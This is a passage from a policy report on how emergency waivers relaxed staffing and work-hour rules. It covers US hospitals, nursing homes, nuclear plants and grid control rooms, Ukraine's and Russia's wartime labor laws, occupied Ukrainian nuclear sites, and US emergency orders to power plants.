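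To be paid by Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, US hospitals must meet federal conditions on staffing and care. Section 1135 of the Social Security Act lets the health secretary waive many of these conditions, but only where both a presidential emergency declaration and a public health emergency are in force. Both were in force by 13 March 2020, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, then issued blanket waivers that hospitals could use without applying.

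The federal waivers mostly changed supervision, training and paperwork. CMS had no fixed nurse-to-patient ratio to suspend, because the federal conditions require only adequate numbers of nurses. California does have a fixed ratio, under a 1999 law, and a federal waiver couldn't suspend it.

In December 2020, as COVID-19 patients filled intensive care units, California offered hospitals quick waivers lasting up to 60 days. The revised limits were still staffing minimums, but much weaker ones:

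| Unit | Usual maximum patients per nurse | Maximum under the waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 2 | 3 |
| Emergency department | 4 | 6 |
| General medical and surgical wards | 5 | 7 |

The state's main nurses' union protested the waivers. In February 2021, with admissions falling, the state ended the quick procedure after about two months.

Several studies suggest how much such a change could matter. In 2002 Linda Aiken and colleagues compared 168 Pennsylvania hospitals that had treated about 232,000 surgical patients, and found that each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of death within 30 days. Hospitals with more nurses may also be better in other ways, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they measured.

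In a 2011 study, Jack Needleman and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing patients within a single large hospital. They matched about 198,000 admissions with staffing on nearly 177,000 shifts. A patient's risk of death rose by about 2% for each shift on which nursing time fell at least eight hours below the unit's target. Because the study follows short-term shortages in the same place, it is closer to the situation under a temporary waiver.

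Studies of staffing laws have found mixed results. A 2012 study by Andrew Cook and colleagues found that California's nurse-to-patient ratios had given hospitals more nurses without improving the two measures of patient safety it examined. In Queensland, Australia, Matthew McHugh and colleagues compared 27 hospitals that had to meet a new ratio in 2016 with 28 that didn't. Deaths rose slightly in the hospitals without the requirement but not in those subject to it, and the hospitals that improved staffing most tended to have better results.

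The harm from California's waivers is hard to separate from the harm from the epidemic, because hospitals asked for waivers when they had the most severely ill patients. Sameer Kadri and colleagues studied 558 US hospitals and associated nearly a quarter of their COVID-19 deaths between March and August 2020 with the strain of large surges. That strain included shortages of beds and equipment as well as nurses. Without a waiver, a hospital might also have had to turn patients away, and a patient is probably better off sharing an intensive care nurse with two others than having no nurse.

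### Aides without full training, and hospitals without a nurse on site

Nursing home aides, who wash, feed and move residents, normally need at least 75 hours of training and must pass an assessment within four months of starting. In March 2020 CMS waived the deadline, and many homes hired temporary aides after an eight-hour online course, a form of dilution like that used in British factories in 1915. CMS still required aides to be competent at the tasks they performed, but largely let the homes judge whether they were.

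CMS ended the training waiver for nursing home aides in June 2022, almost a year before the public health emergency ended, and gave existing aides four more months to qualify. It cited inspectors' findings of serious problems in residents' care, including weight loss and pressure sores. Those findings don't show that the temporary aides caused these problems, since homes were also short of experienced staff and had kept families away.

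The evidence on nursing homes supports having more staff, but little of it covers training. Yue Li and colleagues studied 215 homes in Connecticut early in the pandemic. Among those with at least one case, an extra 20 minutes of registered nurses' time per resident per day was associated with 22% fewer infections. Better-staffed homes may also have had more space or better equipment.

From November 2020, CMS let approved hospitals treat some patients at home without meeting the usual requirement to have nursing staff on the premises around the clock. In return, staff had to visit each patient at least twice a day, stay reachable at all times and be able to respond quickly in an emergency.

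The hospital-at-home arrangement has survived the pandemic because Congress has repeatedly extended it. In 2024 CMS reported lower death rates among patients treated at home than among similar patients in hospital, but hospitals choose patients stable enough to go home. Nurses and paramedics still visit patients, but remote monitoring had made a rule about physical presence look unnecessary, and the emergency gave hospitals a chance to show that they could work without it.

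### Why some rules returned sooner

| Relief | Expiry | Main compensating measure | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truckers' hours, 2020 | Every few months, with repeated renewals | A 10-hour break before ordinary work | October 2022 |
| Fuel haulers' hours, 2026 | 16 December 2026 | A 16-hour cap and minimum rest | Due when the waiver ends |
| Pilots' training and medicals | Extra months for each pilot | Recent flying and online courses, for some | During 2021, as the extensions ran out |
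| California nurse ratios | Up to 60 days for each hospital | A looser ratio | From February 2021 |
| Nursing-home aides' training | End of the public health emergency | Homes' own checks of competence | From June 2022 |
| Nurses on hospital premises | End of the emergency, then dates set by Congress | Daily visits and remote contact | Not restored for approved hospitals |

All of these measures had some kind of end date, so the date alone can't explain why California's nurse staffing ratios returned within months while the limits on truckers' hours took 31 months. California's nurses wanted their old ratios back and had a union to demand them. Truckers' organizations wanted the waiver to last longer. Many drivers are paid by the mile, and other road users have no comparable organization.

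A short expiry date is also of limited use if the regulator doesn't know how a waiver is being used. FMCSA had to reconsider its pandemic declaration every few months, but for most of the first two years it didn't know how many carriers were relying on it. When it later shortened the automatic relief to 14 days, it couldn't always decide on extensions in good time. A waiver that allows a required post to go unfilled could include monthly reports from the start on every unfilled shift and every accident, so that the regulator has evidence when it considers renewal.

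## Nuclear and grid control rooms in the pandemic

Like truckers, nuclear plant workers could work longer hours during the pandemic. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission relaxed its limits on working time from March 2020, but it offered plants no relief from the rule on how many operators must be on shift. It let operators work longer partly so that plants could keep meeting that rule.

### Two rules for one room

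The staffing minimum dates from July 1983, four years after the accident at Three Mile Island. According to Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance, it applies at all times so that operators can respond to normal and emergency conditions. A site with one running reactor needs at least two operators and two senior operators. One senior operator must always be in the control room, with another licensed person at the controls. If someone falls ill during a shift, the plant typically has two hours to find a replacement.

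Automatic systems can shut down a reactor, and a reactor running at steady power needs few adjustments. The requirement for four people is therefore partly a legal choice.

The limits on hours came in 2008. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers*, the Commission narrowed them to operators, maintenance workers and security guards, whose mistakes could do immediate harm. It left out engineers because colleagues check their calculations.

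A plant can waive a limit for one worker only after a supervisor assesses him within four hours of the limit. The supervisor must find that he isn't fatigued or set conditions on his work, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue*.

### One operator's week

The ordinary limits below come from *Work hours* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The exemption terms come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff guidance, *COVID-19 Related Exemptions from NRC Part 26 Regulations* (2020).

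| Limit | Ordinary rule | 2020 exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Any 24 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Any 48 hours | 26 hours | No separate limit |
| Any 7 days | 72 hours | 86 hours |
| Break between shifts | 10 hours, or 8 at some schedule changes | 10 hours |
| Longer break | 34 hours in any 9 days | None |
| Days off, on 12-hour shifts | 2.5 a week on average, or an average week of at most 54 hours | 6 in any 30 days, with at most 14 shifts in a row |

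An operator on 12-hour shifts who takes the required average of 2.5 days off a week works an average of 4.5 shifts, or 54 hours. He can work six shifts, the 72-hour limit, in a busy week, but must work less in other weeks to keep to the average.

Under the exemption, the same operator could work all seven days, for 84 hours, two weeks in a row. Over 30 days he could work 24 shifts, or 288 hours, which averages 67 hours a week. That is about a quarter more than the ordinary average, which comes to about 231 hours over 30 days.

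The ordinary rule already allowed nearly as much work during a refueling outage, when a plant shuts down its reactor to replace fuel and do maintenance. For the first 60 days of an outage, operators working on it need only three days off in every 15, which also permits 67 hours a week. The exemption let operators work those hours while the reactor was running, raised the seven-day limit, and removed the 34-hour break.

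Operators still had to watch one another for signs of fatigue, and they could still make a self-declaration, a formal statement that they were too tired to work. The self-declaration gave them something like the right to refuse work that the sailors at Port Chicago lacked, though it would have been hardest to use when nobody could take over the shift.

### Approval within three days

To get an exemption, a plant's owner had to say that the pandemic had affected staffing and that the plant could no longer meet the ordinary work-hour limits. Staff shortages caused by the plant's own precautions were enough, even if nobody on site was infected, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About COVID-19 Part 26 Work Hour Control Exemption*.

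The Commission considered each site separately and would not accept one request covering a company's whole fleet. But the review was light. The Commission's technical experts approved a model letter in advance, and a project manager then checked each request against a list. The manager could not add conditions beyond the standard ones unless the owner had offered them. The Commission promised an answer within three days, by telephone if necessary. Power Magazine reported that the first seven plants received answers in times ranging from less than 24 hours to three days.

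Those seven plants had 13 of the country's roughly 95 reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC grants work hour exemptions to nuclear plants* (2020), which counted approvals up to 18 April. Each exemption lasted 60 days, and owners could ask for another. In November 2020 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission extended the quick procedure beyond the end of the year and asked for information on the exemptions' cumulative effects, according to its *10 CFR Part 26 Work Hour Requirements*. In February 2021 it granted four more exemptions, covering eight reactors. The Commission's *Issuance of Multiple Exemptions in Response to COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021) lists two of the four as responses to "subsequent" requests, so some plants needed more than one exemption.

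Refueling made the shortage worse. Energize Weekly's *NRC to grant waivers for work-hour limits at nuclear units* (2020) reported that 32 nuclear stations planned outages that spring, each needing hundreds of extra workers. Limerick in Pennsylvania, one of the first seven exempted plants, had about 1,400 people working on its refueling. Local officials asked for a delay, but a spokesman said the plant did "not have that luxury". To reduce the number of workers they needed, the Tennessee Valley Authority postponed two refuelings and Palo Verde in Arizona, also exempted, limited its outage to essential work.

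Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists doubted that making people work fourteen 12-hour days in a row was the best way to limit infection, and he called the idea "alarming" in PBS's *U.S. allowing longer shifts at nuclear plants in pandemic*. Long stretches could reduce the risk of infection because fewer crew changes meant fewer people mixing, but they increased the risk of fatigue, which was hard to measure.

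The public notices show which plants had permission to exceed the limits, but not how many hours their operators worked. Plants normally count individual waivers, which gives some idea of overwork. An exempted plant no longer needed those waivers for the workers its exemption covered, so its count could fall while hours rose. The Commission had also told its resident inspectors to work from home, according to Roll Call's *Citing virus, nuclear agency pulls back inspectors* (2020). In March 2021 inspectors were still evaluating plants' use of overtime, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2021). We can't tell from these records whether the longer weeks led to more mistakes.

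### The minimum that stayed

In April 2020 Roll Call quoted the Commission as saying it would "require plants to shut down if they cannot appropriately staff their facilities". World Nuclear News reported the same warning and the Commission's explanation that longer hours gave plants some flexibility in meeting minimum numbers of operators and guards.

The Commission's documents support these reports. The quick exemption covered only seven numbered paragraphs on working hours, breaks and days off. The Commission's list of rules affected by its pandemic measures also includes radiation protection, fire protection, operators' licenses and security, but not the staffing minimum. Under the license rules, the Commission let some plants postpone operators' retraining and medical examinations, much as the FAA did for pilots.

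The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can legally exempt a reactor from the staffing minimum. Its *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* discusses how the owner of a new reactor would request an exemption. In 2020, the Commission chose not to create a quick way for existing plants to request exemptions.

The choice kept the posts filled but required more work from the operators. A law that protected only the number of operators could have the same result, so it would also need a firm limit on their hours.

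In its published questions and answers, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission addressed whether shutting down all reactors until the pandemic passed would reduce the demand for staff. It answered, "In general, yes," but held that a health emergency and the need for power could justify keeping the reactors running. The FAA made the opposite choice during the 2025 government shutdown, when it cut flights to match the number of controllers available.

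No US reactor is known to have shut down in 2020 for lack of operators, so the Commission never had to carry out its threat. According to PBS, regulators said they had rarely, if ever, ordered an operating plant to close for this reason. Such an order would be much harder to give to ten plants at once, or during a war.

### A shutdown in Britain

In Britain, each nuclear site works out how many qualified people it needs and must satisfy the Office for Nuclear Regulation that this is enough. The regulator has no national table of operator numbers. Setting numbers site by site can match them more closely to each plant, but outsiders may find it harder to tell when a site has lowered its own minimum.

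In March 2020 about 8% of the 11,500 workers at Sellafield, a large nuclear site in northwest England, were isolating at home. The site's managers responded by starting a controlled shutdown of a plant that separated reusable uranium and plutonium from spent fuel. They reduced the work to match the available staff, as the US Commission said operators would have to do at the reactors it regulated.

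Stopping work at the Sellafield plant was an easier decision than closing a power station, because the plant produced no electricity and Sellafield already planned to retire it within a few years. Still, it shows that a nuclear operator will sometimes stop work when staff are short, at least when the work can be delayed.

### Moving in to the control room

Grid control rooms had a similar problem. A few dozen people, trained over months or years, balance electricity supply and demand across a state or region. An outbreak among them could leave a utility with nobody qualified to coordinate its power stations.

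In late March 2020 the New York Independent System Operator, which runs the state's grid, asked for volunteers to live at its two control centers. More than 30 operators and support staff moved into trailers there, cut off from their families. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, opened a third control room to separate its crews. Nuclear plants considered similar isolation and looked into bringing back former operators, according to PBS.

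These companies already had computers that recommended which generators to run and adjusted many of them automatically. They still went to considerable trouble and expense to keep people at the desks, which is good evidence that they didn't think they could manage without operators.

Regulators slightly relaxed the qualification requirements for operators. Federal reliability standards require certified operators in these control rooms, but examination centers had closed. On 18 March 2020 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which enforce the standards, said that until the end of the year they would accept the pandemic as a reason for failing to obtain or maintain certification.

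### Departing from a license in an emergency

Reactor operators also have a standing power to break some rules without asking the Commission first. It is in two paragraphs of federal regulations, 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y), which date from 1983. A plant may depart from its license in an emergency if it meets three conditions:

- The action is reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety.
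- No action allowed by the license that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.
- A licensed senior operator, or someone with more authority, approves it.

For example, a crew might run a pump in a way the license forbids because nothing else is getting water to the reactor core. The approval requirement sets a minimum rank, so a plant manager could also make the decision, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*. A crew that departs from the plant's technical specifications, the detailed operating limits in its license, must normally tell the Commission within an hour, which leaves a record for inspectors to examine.

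The staffing minimum is a condition of the license, so the wording of the emergency power could cover it. A crew that lost a member during an accident might have no choice but to carry on short-handed. The power would hardly justify running short-handed for weeks, because the plant would have the obvious and lawful option of shutting down.

The emergency power also depends on having a qualified person present to recognize that the written rules no longer fit the situation and take responsibility for breaking them. A reactor with no senior operator would need another way to make that decision.

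A separate power lets reactor owners depart from normal requirements in a national security emergency, such as a war, established by an act of Congress or a presidential order. For newer designs, eCFR gives this power in much the same words as the rule for existing reactors. The departure must be immediately needed for national security objectives that the country's top military authority has set through the Commission. A wartime government might describe uninterrupted electricity as such an objective, in which case shutting down would no longer count as an adequate alternative. Whether the power could justify running below the staffing minimum is untested, but a law on required posts would need to rule this out expressly.

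### New rules in 2026

In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed making part of the pandemic relief permanent. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would add an exception to the limits on work hours for "sequestration events", which the law firm Pillsbury describes as events in which conditions outside the plant force staff to stay on site. The plant could then use alternative fatigue controls for up to 60 days without repeatedly requesting waivers.

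Japan added safeguards for workers when it made its higher emergency radiation limit permanent. The Commission, by contrast, proposed to give plants more freedom to exceed its limits and to stop requiring annual reports on fatigue. Without those reports, it would know less about how plants manage fatigue.

The staffing minimum is also changing outside emergencies. In 2021 the Commission's staff accepted a plan by NuScale, a developer of small reactors, for three licensed operators to run up to 12 reactors from one control room. Under Part 53, a licensing framework the Commission finished in March 2026, owners propose their own staffing numbers. If the design depends on operators to control an accident, owners must support those numbers with studies of what people can reliably do, according to eCFR.

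Another proposal, from May 2026, would let some owners of very small reactors design their own programs for keeping workers fit for duty. They would have to show that the radiation dose from an accident would stay within a set limit without any action by an operator. Pillsbury expects many of these reactors to have few staff, extensive automation and remote operation.

There is a good safety argument for these changes. The old staffing table was written for reactors that rely on people to open valves, and a reactor that cools itself needs fewer people. But a government that wanted operators for any reason besides preventing accidents would have to say so in the law. Otherwise a regulator could remove them for good engineering reasons before any war began.

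## Labor rules and nuclear staff in the wars since 2022

In 2020 the US nuclear regulator let operators work longer weeks so that plants could keep their required posts filled. On 15 March 2022, Ukraine's parliament approved a similar change for all critical infrastructure. Russian troops had already captured two of the country's nuclear sites.

### Ukraine's 60-hour week

Ukraine's Law No. 2136 took effect on 24 March 2022. At first it let employers in general raise the working week from 40 hours to 60, according to mind's *Ukraine*. Parliament soon revised the law because its first months had exposed gaps and contradictions, the law firm Avellum writes in *Labour Relations During Martial Law*. From 19 July, only employers in critical infrastructure could use the 60-hour week.

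| Rule for critical infrastructure | Ordinary law | Under martial law |
|---|---|---|
| Normal working week | 40 hours | Up to 60 hours |
| Week in jobs with reduced hours | Usually 36 hours or less | Up to 40 hours |
| Unbroken weekly rest | 42 hours | 24 hours |
| Public holidays | Days off | Ordinary working days |
| Leave | A legal right | Employer may refuse all but maternity and childcare leave |

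People in hazardous jobs have reduced hours, so the 40-hour limit in the second row probably applies to many reactor workers. A Council of Europe committee noted both this limit and the 60-hour one in 2025.

The extra hours earn ordinary pay, so a 60-hour week earns 60 hours' pay, according to the legal newsletter *Optimisation of labour relations in Ukraine during martial law*. The Labor Code normally requires double pay for overtime, which would bring the same week to 80 hours' pay. By dropping the overtime premium, which American war workers kept in 1943, Ukraine's government gave up a way of discouraging long weeks.

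Article 4 of the law lets workers quit without the usual notice if nearby fighting threatens their lives, but not if they work at critical infrastructure. Men of military age can also lose their protection from the draft if they leave, because an employer that the state classes as critical can shield many of its staff only while they work there. A separate martial-law statute bans strikes.

In March 2022 the cabinet stopped most inspections of businesses for the duration of martial law. The July amendments let labor inspectors make unscheduled visits again if a worker or union complained, but only to check dismissals, undeclared work and compliance with the wartime law. An operator could report an employer for exceeding the 60-hour limit, but inspectors had little power to look for such violations themselves.

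These limits end with martial law, as the law firm EVERLEGAL noted in *The Arrangement of Employment Relations under the Martial Law* (2022). When the law took effect, martial law was due to run until 25 April 2022, but parliament has kept renewing it, usually for 90 days at a time. Each renewal also extends the longer working week, and no one has to show that a particular plant still needs it.

### The case for the law and against it

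Ukraine's government had a strong practical case for its wartime labor law, since millions of people had fled and others had joined the army. According to the law's text, employers needed to hire quickly and replace workers who had evacuated or whose whereabouts were unknown. The law also opened more jobs to women by letting them agree to do underground or hazardous work, according to PwC's *The Law on organisation of labour relations under martial law*.

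Critics saw a broader agenda. Links' *Ukraine’s government dismantles labour rights during the war* (2022) reported that the government had long argued that looser labor law would attract investors and reduce undeclared work. Links, a socialist journal, also published an appeal by the Ukrainian left-wing group Sotsialnyi Rukh, which called for a presidential veto and argued that the bill moved the burden of war from the richest to the working majority. Links reported that the group later blacklisted employers for, among other things, using the law to suspend contracts.

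Ukraine's unions had particular reason to object because employers could suspend parts of a collective agreement on their own initiative, as Avellum explains in *Labour Rights During Martial Law May Be Limited*. Britain's craft unions had negotiated the suspension of their rules in 1915 and obtained a written promise that the rules would return, whereas Ukraine's unions could rely only on the law's expiry to end the suspension.

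IndustriALL, a global federation of unions, accepted that the wartime restrictions were "clearly time limited". It objected more strongly, in *Notorious labour law adopted in Ukraine*, to a second law, No. 5371, which let individual contracts replace much of the Labor Code in small and medium-sized firms. This objection was more about bargaining power and dismissal than about the working hours of people in critical jobs.

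The objection most relevant to critical posts came from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labor agency. Its committee of experts holds that a moratorium on labor inspection seriously violates the ILO's inspection conventions, which Ukraine has ratified. The committee had pressed Ukraine about limits on inspection even before the invasion, so the war can't explain all of them. The danger of visiting a plant under shelling doesn't justify keeping inspectors out of workplaces far from the front.

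### Russia's special measures

Russia relaxed its labor rules in July 2022 without declaring martial law at home. Federal Law No. 272-FZ added Article 26.1 to the Law on Defense. When Russian forces conduct operations abroad, the article lets the government set special labor rules for individual organizations, parts of them or single production sites. The rules can cover overtime, night work, work on weekends and holidays, and the timing of annual leave. The same law bars companies from refusing state defense contracts.

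Russia's Labor Code normally limits overtime to four hours over two consecutive days and 120 hours a year. Article 26.1 sets no higher limit, so the government decides how far each site may exceed those figures. The explanatory note to the bill cited a short-term rise in the need to repair weapons.

Ukraine's law covers far more workplaces than Russia's, but its limit on working hours is public. Outsiders can't tell from Russia's statute which factories have longer hours or how long those hours are. Both governments wanted more work from their existing workers, and neither law provides for running a plant without them.

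### The shift that could not go home

At Chernobyl, workers stayed at their posts for weeks although no law had extended their shift. About 210 technicians and guards had arrived the day before Russian troops seized the site on 24 February 2022. Thirteen days later they were still there, with food and water but limited medicine, according to the IAEA's *Update 15* (2022). The Ukrainian regulator could reach them only by e-mail. It had earlier told the IAEA that they were working under "supervision".

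Chernobyl's last reactor closed in 2000, but the site still holds spent fuel and radioactive waste that people must look after. The staff stopped handling nuclear material, which reduced the risk. The Jerusalem Post's *Exhausted Chernobyl staff stop safety-related repairs, Ukraine tells IAEA* reported that by 13 March they had also stopped repairing safety equipment, partly because they were exhausted.

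Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that nuclear staff must be able to rest and work regular shifts. He also listed their capacity to make decisions "free of undue pressure" among seven conditions for keeping a nuclear site safe in a war. Chernobyl's staff lacked both, and no major accident followed, but the site had no running reactor, so this is weak evidence that tired staff can work safely.

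About half the Chernobyl shift left on 20 March 2022, after some 600 hours at the site. Creamer Media's *Half of Chernobyl nuclear facility staff relieved after some 600 hours* (2022) reports that 46 colleagues volunteered to replace them. The rest of the technical staff left the next day, except for 13 who declined, according to the IAEA's *Update 28* (2022). Most of the guards also stayed. The new shift included a second supervisor as a backup.

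Workers at Zaporizhzhia, which Russian forces had captured on 4 March, were still changing shifts regularly, so Russian control doesn't fully explain the long shift at Chernobyl. Zaporizhzhia's workers mostly lived next to the plant, while Chernobyl's staff lived in Slavutych, beyond damaged roads and bridges. The second Chernobyl shift also waited three weeks for relief, the IAEA reported, although the Russians withdrew on 31 March.

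### New contracts at Zaporizhzhia

About 11,500 people worked at Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear power plant, before the invasion. By early 2024 the Russian operating company had 4,500 employees and was considering 940 applications, according to the IAEA's *Update 209* (2024). IAEA (2024) reported that only about 2,000 people were on site on a given day.

Many workers had fled the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, and Russia pressed those who stayed to change employers. An official at Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company that owns the plant, told AFP that workers had to take a Russian passport and sign a contract with the Russian operator or stop coming to work (Manila Bulletin, *Ukrainian nuclear staff barred from Russia-held plant*). From 1 February 2024, Russia barred anyone still employed by Energoatom from the plant. Meanwhile, it brought in staff from Rosatom, its nuclear company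 (Davenport 2024, *Russia Bars Ukrainian Operators From Zaporizhzhia*).

Some of the pressure was violent. Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian organization that documents war crimes, says Russia has illegally detained at least 78 power plant employees and subjected them to torture and abuse. Energoatom counts 14 in long-term detention, 10 of them sentenced to 5 to 25 years in prison. The Kyiv Independent's *Loss of specialists at occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant 'not a major issue'* (2026) reports both figures and says one employee was beaten to death at a police station after refusing to cooperate.

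### Three people in each control room

In February 2024 the plant told IAEA experts about new Russian staffing minimums. A reactor in cold shutdown, with its coolant below boiling point, needed at least three people in its control room. One in hot shutdown, which can still supply steam and heat, needed four. The experts checked three control rooms and found that they complied, according to the IAEA's *Update 211* (2024).

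The plant had previously used one type of operator license for Units 1 to 4 and another for Units 5 and 6. It now gave operators extra simulator training and extended their authorizations to all six units. This made a small workforce easier to schedule, but the training center had only 119 of its original 260 or so staff, and about half of those 119 were new to the plant. Many operators still held Ukrainian authorizations while they sought Russian ones.

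Energoatom says that only 22 of the 159 licensed specialists who worked at the Zaporizhzhia plant before the invasion remain. But in 2025 the IAEA still found three authorized people in each of the six control rooms. Keeping that many there day and night takes 3,024 hours of work a week, or about 76 people working 40 hours each. Twenty-two people would have to work 137 hours each, so Energoatom's figure can't include everyone in the control rooms. Some may not need the license that Energoatom counts, and others presumably hold Russian authorizations that Ukraine doesn't recognize.

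In April 2026 Grossi called the plant "adequately staffed, considering it is in cold shutdown". Energoatom disagreed. Grossi's judgment is plausible, since a reactor that has been off for years produces little heat, so operators have more time to respond. But the IAEA has had to assess staffing with limited access. According to its report *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025), security personnel sometimes prevented its experts from talking openly with staff, and the agency needed better information to assess staff qualifications fully.

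Posts outside the control rooms matter too. In January 2024 the plant told the experts that it no longer had enough people to clean up leaks of boric acid, a job that once had its own department. It also said that its normal staffing standards were lower than Ukraine's. Russia did not need to suspend the Ukrainian standard, because its own regulator had taken over and could set a different one. If a government with a law on required posts lost territory, the occupier could replace that law there in the same way.

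### Still off, and still dangerous

The six reactors at the Zaporizhzhia plant have produced no electricity since September 2022, and all were in cold shutdown throughout the summer of 2025. Russia has nevertheless prepared to run them. In June 2025 its regulator began an inspection for licenses to operate Units 1 and 2, although it expected to require that the shortages of cooling water and outside power be fixed before either unit left cold shutdown. European regulators reject a restart under Russian control. In March 2026 ENSREG and WENRA insisted in their *ENSREG WENRA Statement on Ukraine* (2026) that the plant must first return to Ukraine and that Ukraine's regulator must license any restart.

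By late 2026, getting to work at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant had become dangerous. In July the IAEA condemned the reported killing of the plant's chief engineer (World Nuclear News, *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP*, 2026). In August a drone exploded at a bus stop used by staff, killing one person and injuring 15 (Kyiv Independent, *Drone strike kills worker at Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant, IAEA says*). On 9 November another drone killed an electrician on his way to the plant. Katola counted three reported staff deaths since 29 October, one of them alleged only by Russian officials (*Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work*, 2026). Rosatom blamed Ukraine for the electrician's death, but the IAEA named no attacker.

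On 25 November the Zaporizhzhia plant lost its last outside power line and switched to diesel generators for the 28th time in the war. Four generators started automatically. Staff then shut two down to save fuel and turned off the heating, with the temperature at freezing, according to Report's *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026). The IAEA estimated that the diesel would last more than ten days. It was trying to negotiate a ninth local ceasefire so that crews could reach the damaged line and repair it.

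### Replacing people with other people

At Chernobyl, the occupiers needed the staff they had captured, at least until other workers could reach the plant. Russia depended less on particular workers at Zaporizhzhia. It runs reactors of the same general type at home, so it could send its own specialists and bar Ukrainians who refused to sign. Recruits were still hard to find because the plant is so close to the front.

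Russia's treatment of the Zaporizhzhia staff therefore shows that it still needed operators of some kind, but not that each operator was irreplaceable. Shutting the reactors down reduced that need, but no machine could take over the remaining work. With such a machine, Russia would have had less reason to force workers to sign contracts, and fewer of them would have had to commute under drones.

In 2024, Energoatom had 333 specialists from the Zaporizhzhia plant working at the Khmelnytskyi nuclear plant in western Ukraine and expected more than 1,500 by the end of the year, according to a company announcement. Ukraine would need these workers to restart Zaporizhzhia if it ever regained control of the plant.

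## Emergency orders to power plants, 1935–2026

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which Congress passed in 1935, lets the US Secretary of Energy order a power plant to run, even if it breaches its pollution limits. Since May 2025 the Trump administration has also used the law to stop old plants, most of them coal-fired, from closing. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the administration had no authority to do this at a plant in Michigan, but the plant was still under orders two months later.

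### What the secretary can order

The power applies during "any war in which the United States is engaged". It also applies when the secretary determines that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, or "other causes". He can act on request or on his own, without giving notice or holding a hearing, as the National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* explains.

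According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026), the secretary of energy can require almost any temporary change in how the electricity system operates. Most orders have told plants to generate or grids to connect, but in 2025 the Department of Energy used one to make Puerto Rico's utility clear vegetation around its power lines.

For eighty years the law did not address what a company should do if an order conflicted with a pollution rule. Such a conflict arose in 2005 at the Potomac River plant, a coal-fired station in Alexandria, Virginia, that helped supply central Washington. Its owner, Mirant, shut it down in August after modeling indicated that its emissions could breach federal air-quality standards nearby. The District of Columbia's utility regulator feared blackouts and asked the Department for help. In December the Department ordered Mirant to run the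 plant when a transmission line into the city was out of service. Virginia later fined the company for exceeding an air-quality limit while obeying the order.

Congress settled the conflict in December 2015, in a law mainly about highway funding. If obeying an order makes a company break a federal, state or local environmental law, the company no longer faces civil or criminal penalties for the violation. The protection lasts even if a court later sets the order aside, much like the liability shield in the Defense Production Act. The Department must limit such an order to the hours when it is necessary and keep the environmental harm as low as practicable. The order can last only 90 days, but the Department can renew it as many times as it considers necessary.

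The 2015 amendment mentions only environmental law. Congress would hardly have needed it if an order already overrode every other rule, so a staffing minimum probably stays in force when the secretary orders a plant to run. But some recent orders use looser language. One from July 2026 let the utility Duke Energy run its plants at full output despite "air quality or other permit limitations". If a law required certain posts through each plant's permit, a company could argue that "other permit limitations" included those requirements.

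### How use of the power has grown

Officials used section 202(c) most heavily in the 1940s, when war industries needed more electricity than some regions could generate. They then used it rarely until 2025. The counts below come from the National Law Review and the Congressional Research Service, and some of the periods overlap.

| Period | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1935–1999 | 29 | All known uses, 22 of them connected with the Second World War |
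| 1977–2024 | 21 | Orders |
| 2000–2024 | 16 | Events, some of which led to several orders |
| May 2025 to 1 October 2026 | 23 | Events, some of which led to several orders |
| The two years to autumn 2026 | 61 | Orders |

Counting orders exaggerates the increase somewhat. Winter Storm Fern, in January 2026, led to 20 orders because the Department dealt with many utilities separately and extended some orders. But the number of events has also risen, from 16 in 25 years to 23 in less than a year and a half.

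Much of the recent increase came from grid operators' requests for help during repeated heat waves in the summer of 2026. Only seven of the 23 events since May 2025 involved a plant that its owner wanted to close. POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026) therefore separates orders that delay a retirement from those that deal with immediate stress on the grid.

### Three days in May

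Orders that respond to immediate stress on the grid usually cover short periods. In September 2023, for example, the Department let 17 generating units in Texas exceed their pollution limits for four hours on each of two days.

A 2026 order to PJM, the eastern grid operator, dealt with a newer source of power, the backup generators at data centers. On 17 May PJM reported unusually hot weather. It had already called plants back from maintenance, but it expected to have less than 5,800 megawatts, about the output of six large reactors, in reserve at the next day's peak. It asked for authority to make data centers use their generators so that it would not have to cut off homes.

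The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) granted the request the next day and expired on 20 May. It let PJM call on backup generators at data centers and other large commercial and industrial sites, but only as a last resort before or during forced power cuts. The order excluded generators at hospitals, emergency call centers, water plants and similar sites. PJM had to tell the Department within a day which generators it had used.

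Backup generators often burn diesel, so running them for long periods can worsen local air pollution. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how much the generators covered by such orders have run.

These generators also affect the argument about human chokepoints, because a data center with fuel on site can run its computers for a while without anyone in a grid control room or at a power station. People still have to deliver more fuel and repair the engines, but a law that required staffed posts only on the public grid would not cover those jobs.

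### The Campbell plant

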